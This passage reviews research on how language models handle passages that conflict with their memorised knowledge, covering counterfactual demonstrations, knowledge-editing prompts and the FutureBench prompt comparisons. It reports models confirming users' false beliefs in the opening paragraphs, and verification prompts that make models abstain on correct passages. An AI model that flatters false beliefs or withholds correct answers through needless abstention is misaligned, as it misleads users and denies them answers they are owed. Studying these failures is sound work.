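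The failure also varies widely by model. When a false claim followed "I believe", Gemma 3 27B confirmed the belief in 97% of cases and Llama 3.3 70B in 93%, but the newer Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B did so in only 33%. When the prompt included the sentence against fact-checking, the Qwen model's rate rose to 96%.

Two KaBLE tasks use the same statement, "I believe that *p*", but one asks whether *p* is true and the other asks whether the user believes *p*. On 450 false claims, Llama 3.1 8B correctly rejected the claim 83% of the time when asked whether it was true, but answered yes 59% of the time when asked whether the user believed it. Changing only the question therefore raised the share of answers that went along with the claim from at most 17% to 59%.

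### Testing the two changes separately

Together, these results make it likely that the question contributes more to the opinion-based prompt's effect than "Bob said" does. But the studies used different models, claims and answer formats, so subtracting one study's numbers from another's wouldn't give a reliable estimate. Neither these studies nor the 2023 experiments compare all four combinations of a plain or attributed passage with a factual or opinion question.

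Zhu and colleagues came closest to a full comparison in a further test that varied both the label on the claim and the final instruction. When GPT-5.5 was told to answer based on the reference above, adoption rose from about 80% to 99.6% for claims labelled "Reference:" and from about 11% to 26.8% for those labelled "Example:". The interaction was statistically significant, meaning that the effect of the instruction depended on the label. The effects of a narrator and an opinion question could also depend on each other, but this test included no label naming a speaker and no question about anyone's opinion.

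A direct test has to avoid asking for Bob's opinion when the passage doesn't mention Bob, because the model would have no evidence of his opinion and abstaining would be the faithful answer. The question can ask for the writer's opinion instead, since any passage has a writer.

| | Factual question | Opinion question |
|---|---|---|
| Plain passage | Bosco performed the halftime show. Who performed it? | Bosco performed the halftime show. Who performed it in the writer's opinion? |
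| Attributed passage | The writer said "Bosco performed the halftime show." Who performed it? | The writer said "Bosco performed the halftime show." Who performed it in the writer's opinion? |

Let *M* be the memorization ratio for each combination, with the first subscript showing whether the passage is plain (*p*) or attributed (*a*), and the second whether the question is factual (*f*) or about an opinion (*o*). Then

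effect of attribution alone = *M_af* − *M_pf*

effect of the question alone = *M_po* − *M_pf*

interaction = (*M_ao* − *M_po*) − (*M_af* − *M_pf*)

A negative effect means fewer memorised answers. If asking about the writer's opinion accounts for most of the reduction, the effect of the question should be strongly negative, while the effect of attribution alone should be near zero or even positive. A negative interaction would mean that attribution helps more when the question is about the writer's opinion. In that case, "Bob said" would be useful mainly because it identifies whose opinion the question is about.

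Such a test wouldn't need an unusually large dataset. If the four results were independent, the 2,773 known questions that Zhou and colleagues used for text-davinci-003 would give a standard error of about 0.9 points for each ratio and about 1.8 points for the interaction. Running every question through all four prompts would probably make the estimate more precise.

A third version of the question, ending in "based on the given text", would be worth testing. If it lowered the ratio as much as "in the writer's opinion" did, a prompt writer could leave out the speaker and ask the model what the passage states.

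## Few-shot examples that contain false facts

In few-shot prompting, the user shows the model what to do by putting several solved examples before the real question, and the model tends to continue the pattern. Zhou and colleagues tried "counterfactual demonstrations", examples in which the passage states a false fact and the answer repeats it. Earlier researchers had retrained models on such examples instead of putting them in the prompt.

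### Building and choosing the examples

Each example starts as an ordinary reading-comprehension item, with a passage, a question and a correct answer. Entity substitution then replaces the answer throughout the passage with a different entity, which becomes the new answer. The table shows an invented example, followed by a test question.

| | Passage | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Marie Curie sang the national anthem at Super Bowl 50. | Who sang the national anthem at Super Bowl 50? | Marie Curie |
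| Test question | Bosco performed the halftime show at Super Bowl 51. | Who performed the halftime show at Super Bowl 51? | (left for the model) |

The example's passage says that Marie Curie sang the anthem. Lady Gaga actually sang it, so a model can only get the answer "Marie Curie" from the passage, not from memory.

Substitution can leave traces of the original answer. In the full halftime passage, Bosco performs "her songs" from *Joanne*, a Lady Gaga album. In newer work, a language model rewrites the passage instead. *COFFEQA* (2026), which uses the rewritten passages as training data, prompts the model to replace the old answer with the new one, adjust any words that depend on it grammatically, and change nothing else. That would correct a pronoun but leave the album title.

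The next step is to choose which examples to show, and this choice can greatly affect accuracy. In *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 five random sets of examples for judging whether a film review was positive, and its accuracy ranged from 86.9% to 95.8%. They proposed KATE, a method that instead picks the examples most similar to the test question.

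KATE uses a sentence encoder, a smaller neural network that turns a text into a vector, or list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. If *u* is the vector for the test item and *vᵢ* the vector for candidate example *i*, their cosine similarity is

cos(*u*, *vᵢ*) = (*u* · *vᵢ*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*vᵢ*‖)

The numerator multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products, and dividing by the denominator removes the effect of their lengths. A value near 1 means the vectors point in almost the same direction. Zhou and colleagues ranked their counterfactual examples by this score and put the 16 highest-ranked ones before the test passage and question, or fewer if 16 didn't fit within the model's input limit.

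There is less evidence that similarity matters for increasing reliance on passages. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-3 answered 46% of 100 Natural Questions items correctly with the ten nearest examples and 31% with the ten farthest. But those prompts had no passages, so a similar example could help by mentioning a relevant fact, whereas the fact in a counterfactual example is false. The 2023 experiments didn't include randomly chosen counterfactual examples for comparison.

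### Factual examples made the problem worse

Zhou and colleagues also ran every template with factual examples from the unedited dataset. They tested on the same known questions with substituted passages. The table gives the memorization ratio of text-davinci-003 on Natural Questions.

| Examples in the prompt | Base template | Narrator and instruction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 9.1% |
| Factual | 53.3% | 29.3% |
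| Counterfactual | 7.0% | 3.0% |

The paper's main result is a fall in memorised answers from 35.2% to 3.0%. Counterfactual examples alone, with no narrator or instruction, account for 28.2 points of that drop, or 88%. The reworded template alone reduces the rate by 26.1 points, so the two methods mostly fix the same errors. Adding the reworded template to good counterfactual examples removes more than half of the remaining memorised answers, but only about four questions in a hundred.

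Factual examples raised the ratio under both templates. With the narrator and instruction, it rose from 9.1% to 29.3%. Developers often try to improve a prompt by adding a few solved examples from real data, but here that undid most of the benefit of careful wording.

Llama-2-7B-chat gave similar results, with one exception. Factual examples lowered its ratio from 44.6% to 41.1% under the base template but raised it from 15.1% to 27.5% under the combined template. Counterfactual examples lowered the ratio to 8.4% under the base template and 5.2% under the combined template.

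The largest fall came in relation extraction. To create a conflict, Zhou and colleagues took a sentence that expresses a different relation and inserted the original names. The names of Bill Gates and Microsoft could end up in a sentence about a shareholder, for example. Llama-2's ratio was 81.6% with no examples, 69.4% with factual examples and 16.2% with counterfactual ones. The narrator and instruction had only reduced it to 72.8%, so for this model and task the examples achieved what rewording couldn't. (The paper's text gives the overall improvement as 57.3 points, which is the distance from that 72.8%, not from 81.6%, to the 15.5% that the same wording reached with counterfactual examples.)

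However, Llama-2 was still poor at the task. Its F1, which combines the share of its reported relations that were right with the share of the correct relations it found, was 38.9%, although 76.3% of its outputs agreed with the altered sentence. One possible reason for the gap is that many of the altered sentences express no listed relation. F1 for this task normally doesn't count correct "no relation" answers, but the memorization ratio might. If so, the examples could have lowered the ratio partly by making the model answer "no relation" more often. The memorization ratio fell much less for text-davinci-003, which was already competent at the task, from 22.5% to 14.8%.

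### What the examples change

Zhou and colleagues think that factual examples don't show a model that it needs the passages. Natural Questions mostly asks about well-known facts, so a model could answer every factual example correctly while ignoring its passage. Counterfactual examples require the passages because their answers appear nowhere else.

The examples show the model how to format an answer, and this may be their main effect. The exact-match score, which gives no credit for answers with extra words, rose from 6.2% with no examples to 80.2% with counterfactual ones. The results on unedited passages, where the passage and the model's memory agree, help to separate the examples' effect on format from their effect on which source the model uses.

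| Examples (base template) | Edited passage: output contains its answer | Edited passage: exact match | Unedited passage: output contains its answer | Unedited passage: exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.0% | 6.2% | 92.1% | 11.1% |
| Factual | 43.3% | 35.1% | 93.2% | 77.8% |
| Counterfactual | 86.9% | 80.2% | 93.6% | 82.1% |

On unedited passages, both factual and counterfactual examples greatly raised exact match but barely changed how often the output contained the right answer, so the model learns to give short answers from any solved example. On edited passages, factual examples made the model give the passage's answer less often than it did with no examples, while counterfactual examples made it do so far more often. Format can't explain this difference, because both kinds of example had the same format.

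Better formatting explains a good part of the exact-match gain. With factual examples, 43.3% of answers came from the passage, and 81% of those (35.1 points) were in exactly the expected form, compared with about 11% with no examples. If a prompt improved the format that much without changing how often the model answered from the passage, exact match would be about 59.0% × 0.81, or 48%. That increase from 6.2% would account for more than half of the full rise to 80.2%.

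Factual examples may also do harm for a simpler reason than a shortcut. KATE selects examples on similar subjects, and these may contain the answer the model has memorised. The factual version of the anthem example ends in "Lady Gaga", which is also the memorised answer to the halftime question. Repeating a name in the prompt could well make the model more likely to produce it. Removing every example that mentions the memorised answer, or choosing factual examples at random, would test this, but Zhou and colleagues report neither test.

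A more serious concern is that the same substitution procedure produced both the examples and the test questions. Random swaps leave a name that doesn't fit the rest of the passage, and the model might have learned to answer with whichever name seems out of place. That habit would be useless in a document that someone has written or updated normally, because the new answer fits its surroundings.

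The results on unedited passages don't settle the question. Counterfactual examples did no harm there, but a model with the narrow habit would find no odd name and could answer from memory, which was correct for all of these questions. The relation extraction results don't settle it either, because the examples and test items were again constructed the same way. Useful evidence would come from constructing them differently, for instance by testing substituted examples on passages that a person has revised or a language model has written from scratch.

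A further control would keep the false passages in the examples and change only the examples' answers. Ying, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Intuitive or Dependent?*, built such prompts for ChatGPT and Vicuna-13B, a smaller open model. The examples' answers give the truth in the first version, follow the false passage in the second, and mix the two in the third. If the answers, and not just the false passages, determine which source a model uses, the first version should produce more memorised answers than the second, even though both contain the same false passages.

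### Randomly chosen examples

Si, Gan and colleagues used false-fact examples a few months before the experiments with Bob, in *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable* (2022). They selected 21,188 Natural Questions items that code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the GPT-3.5 generation, could answer without a passage. They used the same entity substitution to make passages that conflicted with the model's answers, then put 16 randomly chosen counterfactual examples in the prompt.

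The model gave the passage's answer to 85.4% of the questions and its memorised answer to 4.5%. That is a memorization ratio of 5.0%, close to the 7.0% for text-davinci-003 with retrieved examples. On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, the figures were 84.8% and 7.1%, for a ratio of 7.7%. The models and question sets differ too much for a precise comparison, but a low ratio clearly doesn't require retrieval.

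Si and colleagues didn't test prompts with factual examples or with no examples, so their experiment can't show how much the false facts contributed. They compared their results with those of T5, a much smaller model trained for the task, which gave the passage's answer to only 33% of questions. Older OpenAI models given the same kind of prompt also did worse, at 57.9% for text-davinci-001 and 40.0% for the smaller text-curie-001, mostly because their answers often matched neither source.

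Another of their experiments shows that GPT-3 could overgeneralise from its examples. They used BBQ, a test of social bias in which some passages answer the question and others leave it open. When all eight examples were open questions answered with "can't be determined", the model got 99.9% of the open questions right but only 13.2% of the answerable ones. With a balanced mix of examples, it scored 96.8% and 76.0% respectively.

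Every counterfactual demonstration in the 2023 experiments has a passage that contains the answer, so a model could overgeneralise from these too and take a name from the passage even when the passage doesn't answer the question. Zhou and colleagues didn't test this. For unanswerable questions they used three ordinary news-quiz examples, and the effect on Llama-2 was rather like the one on BBQ. Under the base template, the examples raised its accuracy from 14.3% to 69.4% on questions that the passage didn't answer, but lowered it from 88.7% to 56.5% on questions that the passage did answer.

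### Examples of when to ignore the new fact

*Can We Edit Factual Knowledge by In-Context Learning?* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2023) directly addressed overgeneralisation in knowledge editing, which means getting a model to use a new fact without disturbing its other knowledge. Its method, IKE, states the new fact in one sentence instead of a passage and puts 32 examples of three types before it. The table shows one example of each type, all following the false statement that the composer Sylvano Bussotti plays jazz.

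| Type | Text to continue | Continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | What does Sylvano Bussotti play? They play | jazz |
| Update | Sylvano Bussotti performs | jazz |
| Retain | The genre played by Fritz Kreisler is | violin |

Copy examples repeat the new fact, update examples apply it to a different wording, and retain examples don't use it because the question is about someone else. The ratio is 1:3:4, so half of the examples don't use the new fact. *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022) had already included unaffected facts among its examples, and each example explained why the edit did or didn't apply.

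Zheng and colleagues tested the method on 2,000 edits from CounterFact, a dataset of mostly false new facts. One edit changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The model should then assign "English" a higher probability than "French" in reworded questions about Darrieux, but "French" should remain more probable for the native language of Montesquieu. The scores compare only these two probabilities, so they don't show what the model would write on its own. The results below are for GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters.

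| Prompt | Prefers new answer when reworded | Keeps old answer for other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| No new fact | 15.9% | 83.2% |
| New fact, no examples | 91.0% | 37.9% |
| New fact, all three types of example | 95.2% | 77.0% |
| Same, without retain examples | 99.8% | 11.5% |
| Same, without update examples | 73.8% | 83.4% |
| Same, with randomly chosen examples | 95.8% | 45.0% |

When the prompt only stated a new fact, GPT-J kept the old answer for other subjects in just 37.9% of cases. Adding the full set of examples prevented most of these errors. Without the retain examples, the errors were more common than with no examples at all. The remaining examples all ended with the new answer, much as every counterfactual demonstration ends with the passage's answer.

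Random examples were just as good as retrieved ones at making GPT-J apply the new fact, which agrees with the results from Si and colleagues, but they were much worse at keeping other facts unchanged. A retain example probably helps most when it resembles the fact that the model must not change.

This protection may not matter for a system whose questions are always about the supplied passage. But when an assistant keeps a document in its prompt over a long conversation, many of the user's later questions will have nothing to do with the document. That assistant's prompt should probably include retain examples, or at least some examples whose passage doesn't answer the question.

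*Dynamic Retriever for In-Context Knowledge Editing via Policy Optimization* (2025) warns that too many unhelpful retain examples can make a model revert to its outdated memory, and trains a retriever to decide how many examples each question needs. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same three types of examples. Each new fact also lengthens the prompt, which limits the number of edits. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) found IKE less accurate than its own method on both reworded questions and unrelated facts.

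### Conflicts unlike the examples, and newer models

A few experiments give some evidence on whether the effect carries over to conflicts unlike the examples. Zheng and colleagues replaced the one-sentence facts in 100 cases with longer Wikipedia text, edited to contain the new answer. IKE scored 75% on applying the new fact and 73% on leaving unrelated facts unchanged, compared with 65% and 64% for the same text without examples. The examples still helped, but on unrelated facts they helped much less than they had with one-sentence facts. With only 100 cases, gains of about ten points could be partly due to chance.

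Si and colleagues found that, in ordinary reading comprehension, eight examples from one group of datasets worked as well on six other datasets as examples from those six, with an average F1 of 77.2% either way. They suggest that examples mostly show the model which task it is doing. If so, examples of answering from the passage might also work on other datasets, but this experiment didn't require the model to override its memory.

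*Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (Minder, Du and colleagues, 2024) reports the closest test that uses false statements. It paired statements, such as one placing Paris in England, with an instruction either to answer only from the context or to ignore it. A model got credit for an item only if it answered correctly under both instructions. When the prompt included solved examples, models in the Llama-3.1-8B family did very well on items like those examples. On items from other datasets, they did clearly better than with no examples. Because each example included an instruction, the improvement may come from learning to follow the instruction rather than from the false facts.

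Minder and colleagues also found a possible mechanism for broad transfer. In a model trained on this task, they identified a single direction in one layer's internal values that determines whether the model answers from the context or from memory. Adjusting the values along this direction also controlled that choice in versions of the model without this training, and with prompts that contained no instruction. If counterfactual examples move a model along this direction, their effect shouldn't depend much on how someone created the conflict. The effect should depend more on this if the examples only encourage the model to look for odd names. Measuring the values along this direction with and without the examples would help distinguish these two explanations.

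Applying a new fact in a different form is harder. *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing* (2023), which includes Llama 3 8B in a later version, tested IKE on questions that reverse the edited fact. For example, a model might read who a country's president is and then have to name the country that person leads. IKE scored 92% to 98% on questions in the original direction but only 38% to 54% on the reversed ones.

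No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to repeat the comparison of factual and counterfactual demonstrations on a reasoning model or a current instruction-tuned one. The closest recent results are for IKE on older models. Zheng and colleagues reported that Llama-2-7B-chat preferred the new answer for 95.7% of reworded questions and kept the old answer for 83.7% of questions about other subjects. *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports scores for Llama-2-7B on a different dataset of 99.6% on the edited facts but 64.1% on unrelated ones.

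Researchers have returned to training models on counterfactual examples. *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (2025) included them among the synthetic tasks it used to train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) retrained GPT-4o on 160 such examples with written reasoning. A model trained this way may gain little from 16 more examples in its prompt, and the 2023 figures can't be used to predict how much.

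## Warning of a conflict and stating which source wins

Solved examples take work to write and make the prompt longer. A developer can instead add a sentence or two about what the model should do when the passage conflicts with its memory. Prompts often combine three such instructions: a conflict warning (the passage may contradict the model's knowledge or may be wrong), a request to check (judge the passage before answering), and a source-priority rule (whether to follow the passage or the model's knowledge).

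For the Super Bowl passage, a warning might be "The passage may contain errors", a request to check might be "Check that the passage is reliable", and a priority rule might be "If the passage contradicts what you know, answer from the passage". Of the three, only a priority rule that tells models to answer from the passage makes them follow it more. Warnings tend to make models follow it less, and requests to check often make them abstain, even when the passage is true.

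### What the FutureBench prompts contain

Lai and Huang built FutureBench, a benchmark of 3,629 questions about news events, to compare prompts like these on identical questions and passages. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, wrote the true, false and insufficient passages for each question, all of similar length. Lai and Huang tested six models, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered only the questions about newer events. The table gives the decisive words of eight prompts, all of which call the passage "the context".

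| Prompt | Decisive words | Warning | Check | Which source wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | "provide the answer you believe is correct" | May be "even incorrect" | No | Model's knowledge |
| Passage-first | "Prefer the context over your own knowledge when they conflict" | No | No | Passage |
| Verify | "Use the context as the primary basis for your decision" | Only implied | Sufficiency and trustworthiness | Passage |
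| Soft | "prefer your own knowledge" | "may or may not be accurate" | Weigh the passage against knowledge | Knowledge, if the passage seems wrong |
| Brief | "answer based on the context" | Only implied | Reliability and sufficiency | Passage, if it passes the check |
| CoT-Extended | "trust the context as the main source" (one of three options) | Only implied | Relevance, consistency and credibility | Model decides |
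| Adversarial-Aware | "Your own knowledge takes precedence over the provided context" | May be "deliberately misleading" | No | Model's knowledge |
| Knowledge-Anchor | "stick with your knowledge" | Passage "likely wrong" if it disagrees | Compare the passage with the model's own answer | Model's knowledge |

The Baseline prompt warns that the passage may be wrong and favours the model's knowledge over it. Passage-first removes the warning and reverses the priority, so comparing the two prompts can't show how much either change contributes.

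None of the eight prompts combines a plain warning of a conflict with an instruction to follow the passage, such as "This passage may contradict what you know; answer from it anyway". FutureBench therefore gives no direct evidence about this combination, which a developer would want for software that extracts what a document states.

### The newest questions

Lai and Huang compared four of the prompts on 902 questions about events from December 2025 to April 2026, all later than the training data of every tested model. The table shows how often each model adopted the false answer.

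| Model | Baseline | Passage-first | Verify | Soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 82.3% | 97.3% | 95.6% | 69.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.7% | 96.7% | 79.2% | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 93.6% | 97.0% | 92.8% | 92.7% |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 95.1% | 97.5% | 95.0% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.1% | 97.0% | 92.2% | 94.6% |

Passage-first had the highest adoption in every model. Most of the models already had high adoption under Baseline, so the increases look small except in o4-mini. Compared with Baseline, Passage-first cut the number of answers that didn't follow the passage by about 85% in o4-mini, 65% in Llama 4 Maverick and 39% in DeepSeek-V3. In o4-mini, 136 answers switched to the planted one and none switched away.

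Telling o4-mini which source to prefer worked about as well as a stricter prompt that allowed it to use *only* the passage. It reached 97.3% with the first and 96.6% with the second.

However, these questions are a poor test of context–memory conflict, because the models knew few of the answers and so usually had no memory for the passage to contradict. Lai and Huang didn't run Passage-first on the older events, where the passages would have conflicted with many more memorised answers.

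Verify also gives the passage priority, but adds a check. Adoption was lower with Verify than with Passage-first in all five models, by 17.5 points in Llama 4 Maverick and 1.8 in o4-mini. The answers that replaced the planted ones suggest that the difference did not come from the check catching false passages.

Verify tells the model to abstain if the passage is unreliable, whereas Passage-first lets it use its own knowledge if the passage is insufficient. When Lai and Huang replaced Baseline with Verify across all 1,802 newer questions, 242 of Llama 4 Maverick's answers stopped repeating the planted claim, but 239 of them became abstentions and only three became correct. With true passages, the same change turned 339 correct answers into abstentions.

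In all six models, Verify suppressed more correct answers than planted false ones. It made GPT-5.1 withhold 43 planted answers and 162 correct ones, and made Claude 3.7 Sonnet withhold 243 and 290. A model with no information about an event has little basis for telling a true news story from an invented one, so roughly equal numbers would be unsurprising. The models might have withheld more correct answers because the false passages stated their answers more plainly, which would be a flaw in the test material.

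### Older events, where the models have answers of their own

The 1,827 older questions cover events from January 2020 to April 2024. Models could answer many of these from memory, so false passages created conflicts. The table compares Baseline with Verify.

| Model | Adoption, Baseline | Adoption, Verify | Accuracy on true passages, Baseline | Accuracy on true passages, Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
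| o4-mini | 33.9% | 87.0% | 85.8% | 64.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 74.8% | 92.3% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 82.1% | 91.6% | 84.2% | 65.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 86.8% | 82.9% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% | 86.8% | 77.4% | 55.9% |

Here, adding "verify the passage" to the prompt led to more false answers in every model and more than doubled o4-mini's rate, although a developer would probably add it to reduce them. When asked whom Joe Biden nominated in December 2020 to lead the US health department, o4-mini correctly answered Xavier Becerra without a passage. It gave the same answer under Baseline with a false passage naming Julian Castro, but answered Castro under Verify.

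Most of the new false answers replaced correct ones. In GPT-5.1, 599 answers switched to the planted claim under Verify, and 552 of those had been correct under Baseline. The increase was also larger on questions the model could answer without a passage. For GPT-5.1, it was 37.3 points on those questions and 13.9 points on the others.

The wording of Verify helps explain this. It tells the model to check whether the passage has enough evidence and is consistent and relevant, and an invented news story can meet all those conditions. The prompt lets the model use its own knowledge only to detect "obvious contradictions or unsupported claims". If the passage passes these checks, the model should answer from it. Verify therefore mostly tells the model to prioritize the passage, while giving it the option to abstain.

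Passage priority probably isn't the only cause, though. Lai and Huang tried Brief and CoT-Extended with o4-mini on the 902 newest questions, and adoption was 89.5% and 93.0%, compared with 82.3% for Baseline. CoT-Extended leaves the choice of source to the model. Under this prompt, the model checks only whether the passage is relevant, consistent and credible, and isn't told to compare it with its own answer. Soft does include that comparison, and o4-mini's adoption under it was 69.0%. Perhaps checking only the passage makes a false but fluent passage look acceptable, but the prompts differ in too many other ways to establish this.

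The jump from 33.9% to 87.0% is an improvement in context faithfulness, since o4-mini followed far more of the passages. But the lower accuracy on true passages is a failure by any standard. GPT-5.1 lost 550 correct answers on true passages, 536 of which became abstentions.

Under Verify, o4-mini sometimes failed on the same question with both the correct and the incorrect passage. Asked which caucus Marjorie Taylor Greene and Paul Gosar tried to form in April 2021, it abstained when the passage gave the right name, the America First Caucus, and repeated the wrong name when the passage gave a wrong one. It failed in both ways on 195 of the 877 questions that it had answered correctly with both passages under Baseline.

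Some of the abstentions may be reasonable, because the software that checked the true passages confirmed only that they contained the answer's text, and a passage can mention a name without answering the question. Under Baseline, a model could fill such a gap from memory. With passages that lacked the answer by design, GPT-5.1 abstained on only 5.3% of the older questions but 59.7% of the newer ones, so it does fill gaps from memory when it can.

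### Giving the model's knowledge priority

Adversarial-Aware combines a strong warning with knowledge priority. Each model answered some of the older questions correctly under Baseline but gave the planted wrong answer under Verify. Adversarial-Aware restored the correct answer on between 82.5% (DeepSeek-V3) and 98.9% (GPT-5.1) of these questions.

These percentages are less impressive than they sound, because Baseline had answered all these questions correctly and going back to it would have restored every answer. A fairer test compares Adversarial-Aware with Baseline on known items generally, and Adversarial-Aware still does better. On these items, adoption fell from 33.1% with Baseline to 12.9% with Adversarial-Aware for GPT-5.1, and from 63.2% to 29.8% for DeepSeek-V3. Accuracy on true passages changed by less than a percentage point in every model.

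DeepSeek-V3 repeated the passage 63.2% of the time under Baseline, even though that prompt told it to give the answer it believed and it could answer correctly without the passage. A mild rule favouring the model's own knowledge had limited effect on DeepSeek-V3, while such rules had much more effect on GPT-5.1 and o4-mini.

On the newest questions, the Adversarial-Aware prompt lowered o4-mini's adoption of false passages from 82.3% to 75.2%, but it also lowered accuracy on true passages by 2.5 points. That trade-off is reasonable if many passages are false, but needless if almost none are.

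All these comparisons have two limitations. The prompts differ in wording as well as in what they instruct, so Lai and Huang caution that the contrasts don't isolate the effect of any single instruction. Also, Gemini 3 Flash both wrote the passages and judged the answers. As a check, GPT-5.1 rejudged 200 of the answers and agreed with Gemini on 92.0% of them, and on 99.4% of a further 6,314. No person checked the disagreements. Judging errors seem unlikely to explain a 53-point difference between prompts that used the same passages and judge, but they could matter for differences of one or two points.

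### A warning without a priority rule

An older study by Ying and colleagues comes closest to testing a warning by itself. They compared instructions with and without a "hint" about misleading passages, using 11,684 multiple-choice questions. Each model got false passages for the questions it could answer from memory and true passages for the rest.

A warning slightly reduced Vicuna-13B's reliance on false passages but led to many more invalid replies, such as "I don't know". The two instructions tested were nearly the same, but one added that the passage "might contradict the real world" and that the model should judge for itself. With this warning, planted answers fell from 2,496 to 2,216. Vicuna could already answer roughly 4,300 of the questions, so its adoption rate dropped from about 58% to 51%. Invalid replies rose from 267 to 1,035, or from 2% to 9% of all questions.

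The ChatGPT comparison shows a similar trade-off, with 264 fewer planted answers and 255 more invalid replies. It's weaker evidence about warnings because the hint didn't include a warning that the passage might be wrong. Its instruction to answer from facts "rather than solely relying on the context" is closer to a priority rule.

Two of the 12 candidate hints came close to warning of a conflict and saying that the passage wins. They told the model to "explain the answer again based on the context I give to you" if its information conflicted with the passage or it was unsure. Ying and colleagues report results for these hints only from a small trial for choosing an instruction, in which ChatGPT scored 81% and 79%. The trial scored answers on factual correctness, so it didn't measure how often the model followed a false passage.

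The two hints were also identical except for a typo, "apply" in place of "reply", yet their scores differed by two points. A gap of that size therefore means little when it separates two prompts that differ in substance.

### Whether the model notices the conflict

An instruction that begins "if the passage contradicts what you know" seems to require the model to detect the contradiction. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2023) tested this ability with GPT-3.5 Turbo in *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models*. They had the model write a short text about each of 9,083 topics, then altered the texts by changing a name, date or number, or by swapping the topic itself for another. They gave the model either the original or the altered text and asked, as a yes-or-no question, whether it conflicted with the model's knowledge.

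GPT-3.5 Turbo detected only 14.4% of real conflicts, though it almost never reported one that wasn't there. Asking it to reason first raised detection to 63.9%. A four-step prompt that had the model write down what it knew and then compare the text with those notes sentence by sentence raised detection to 72.8% but caused more false alarms.

Locating the conflict was harder. The model had to say whether the text contradicted its knowledge on the specific point a question asked about. With a plain prompt, it found 15.1% of these conflicts. Having the model ask and answer its own intermediate questions gave the best F1 score, which combines precision and recall, but the model still found only 47.4% of the conflicts.

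With solved examples in the prompt, Wang and colleagues raised F1 for detecting a conflict from 0.529 to 0.734 by asking whether the text was consistent with the model's knowledge instead of whether it conflicted with it. The same change lowered F1 for locating a conflict from 0.541 to 0.143. "Yes" has opposite meanings in the two questions, so part of the score probably reflects a preference for one word. Scores varied less across wordings when the model reasoned before answering.

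These results are three years old, and current models would probably do better, but the results still suggest why a rule about which source wins can work where a request to check fails. A model can obey "the passage wins" without noticing a conflict, by always answering from the passage. It can obey "your knowledge wins" just as easily if it has a memorised answer. A request to check, however, is useful only if the model notices the problem.

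This may also apply to newer models. Lai and Huang took 31 newer questions on which o4-mini had replaced a correct answer with the planted one under Verify. They asked again, telling the model to first state what it knew and whether the passage agreed, and then answer. It gave the false answer in 27 cases, and its replies didn't mention the earlier answer or point out a conflict. The cases were hand-picked failures, so 27 out of 31 isn't an estimate of how often this happens.

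Wang and colleagues argue that a model should give both answers and let the user choose. When they asked for one answer from the text and one from memory, GPT-3.5 Turbo got both right in 3.1% of cases, usually because it returned only one answer. Their best prompt raised this to 56.9%. It told the model to answer "solely" from one source and "disregard" the other, then repeated the question for the second source. GPT-4 reached 65.6% with a different prompt. Two answers may be better than any priority rule for a person reading the output, but software that needs one value for a database field can't use them.

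### Roles and direct orders

A role assigned in the prompt can also specify which source takes priority. To make models rely on the passage, Ying and colleagues told them to act as a child with no formal education and almost no knowledge, who must respond "solely based on the provided context". To make models rely on memory, they assigned the role of an "all-knowing and all-powerful expert" who must not believe anything in the passage.

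The score for this effect is the share of answers taken from memory minus the share taken from the passage, so it runs from −1 (all from the passage) to 1 (all from memory). GPT-4 scored −0.10 with no role, and its scores with the two roles differed by 0.80. The difference was 0.45 for ChatGPT, 0.31 for Llama-2-13B-chat and 0.15 for the original LLaMA-13B, which was not trained to follow instructions.

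The uneducated child role increases reliance on the passage, but both roles include an explicit instruction about which source to use. Ying and colleagues didn't test the instructions without the roles, so the child role itself may contribute nothing. A developer could reasonably start with the instruction alone.

Telling newer models which source to use is very effective on its own when the conflict is simple. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, gave five models a one-sentence document that contradicted their answer to a factual question, for example by naming the wrong director of a film. One prompt told the model to use only the document. The other warned that the document might contain errors and told the model to use its own knowledge. Each model answered the same 100 questions under both prompts.

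| Model | Followed the document when told to use only the document | Followed the document when told to use its knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 6.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 100% | 70.8% |

The prompts pair a warning with the rule favouring the model's own knowledge but not with the rule favouring the document, so a document-only rule with a warning is untested here too.

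The percentages also seem to leave out answers that matched neither source. Jeripity Venkata's breakdown by how well known each subject is implies that Gemini followed the document on six of the 100 questions under the knowledge prompt. Six is 11.8% of about 51, so roughly half of its answers apparently matched neither the document nor its earlier answer. Telling a model to ignore a document may stop it from repeating the document without making it give its usual answer.

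A rate of 100% seems to contradict the 31-point fall in accuracy that Sun and colleagues found for GPT-5.2 under a similar instruction, but the tasks differ a lot. Jeripity Venkata's document was a single sentence that gave the answer outright. Sun and colleagues used longer, sometimes absurd passages, and the model had to write an explanation and choose among four options, often by drawing an inference. An "only" rule is probably much easier to obey when the model can copy the answer.

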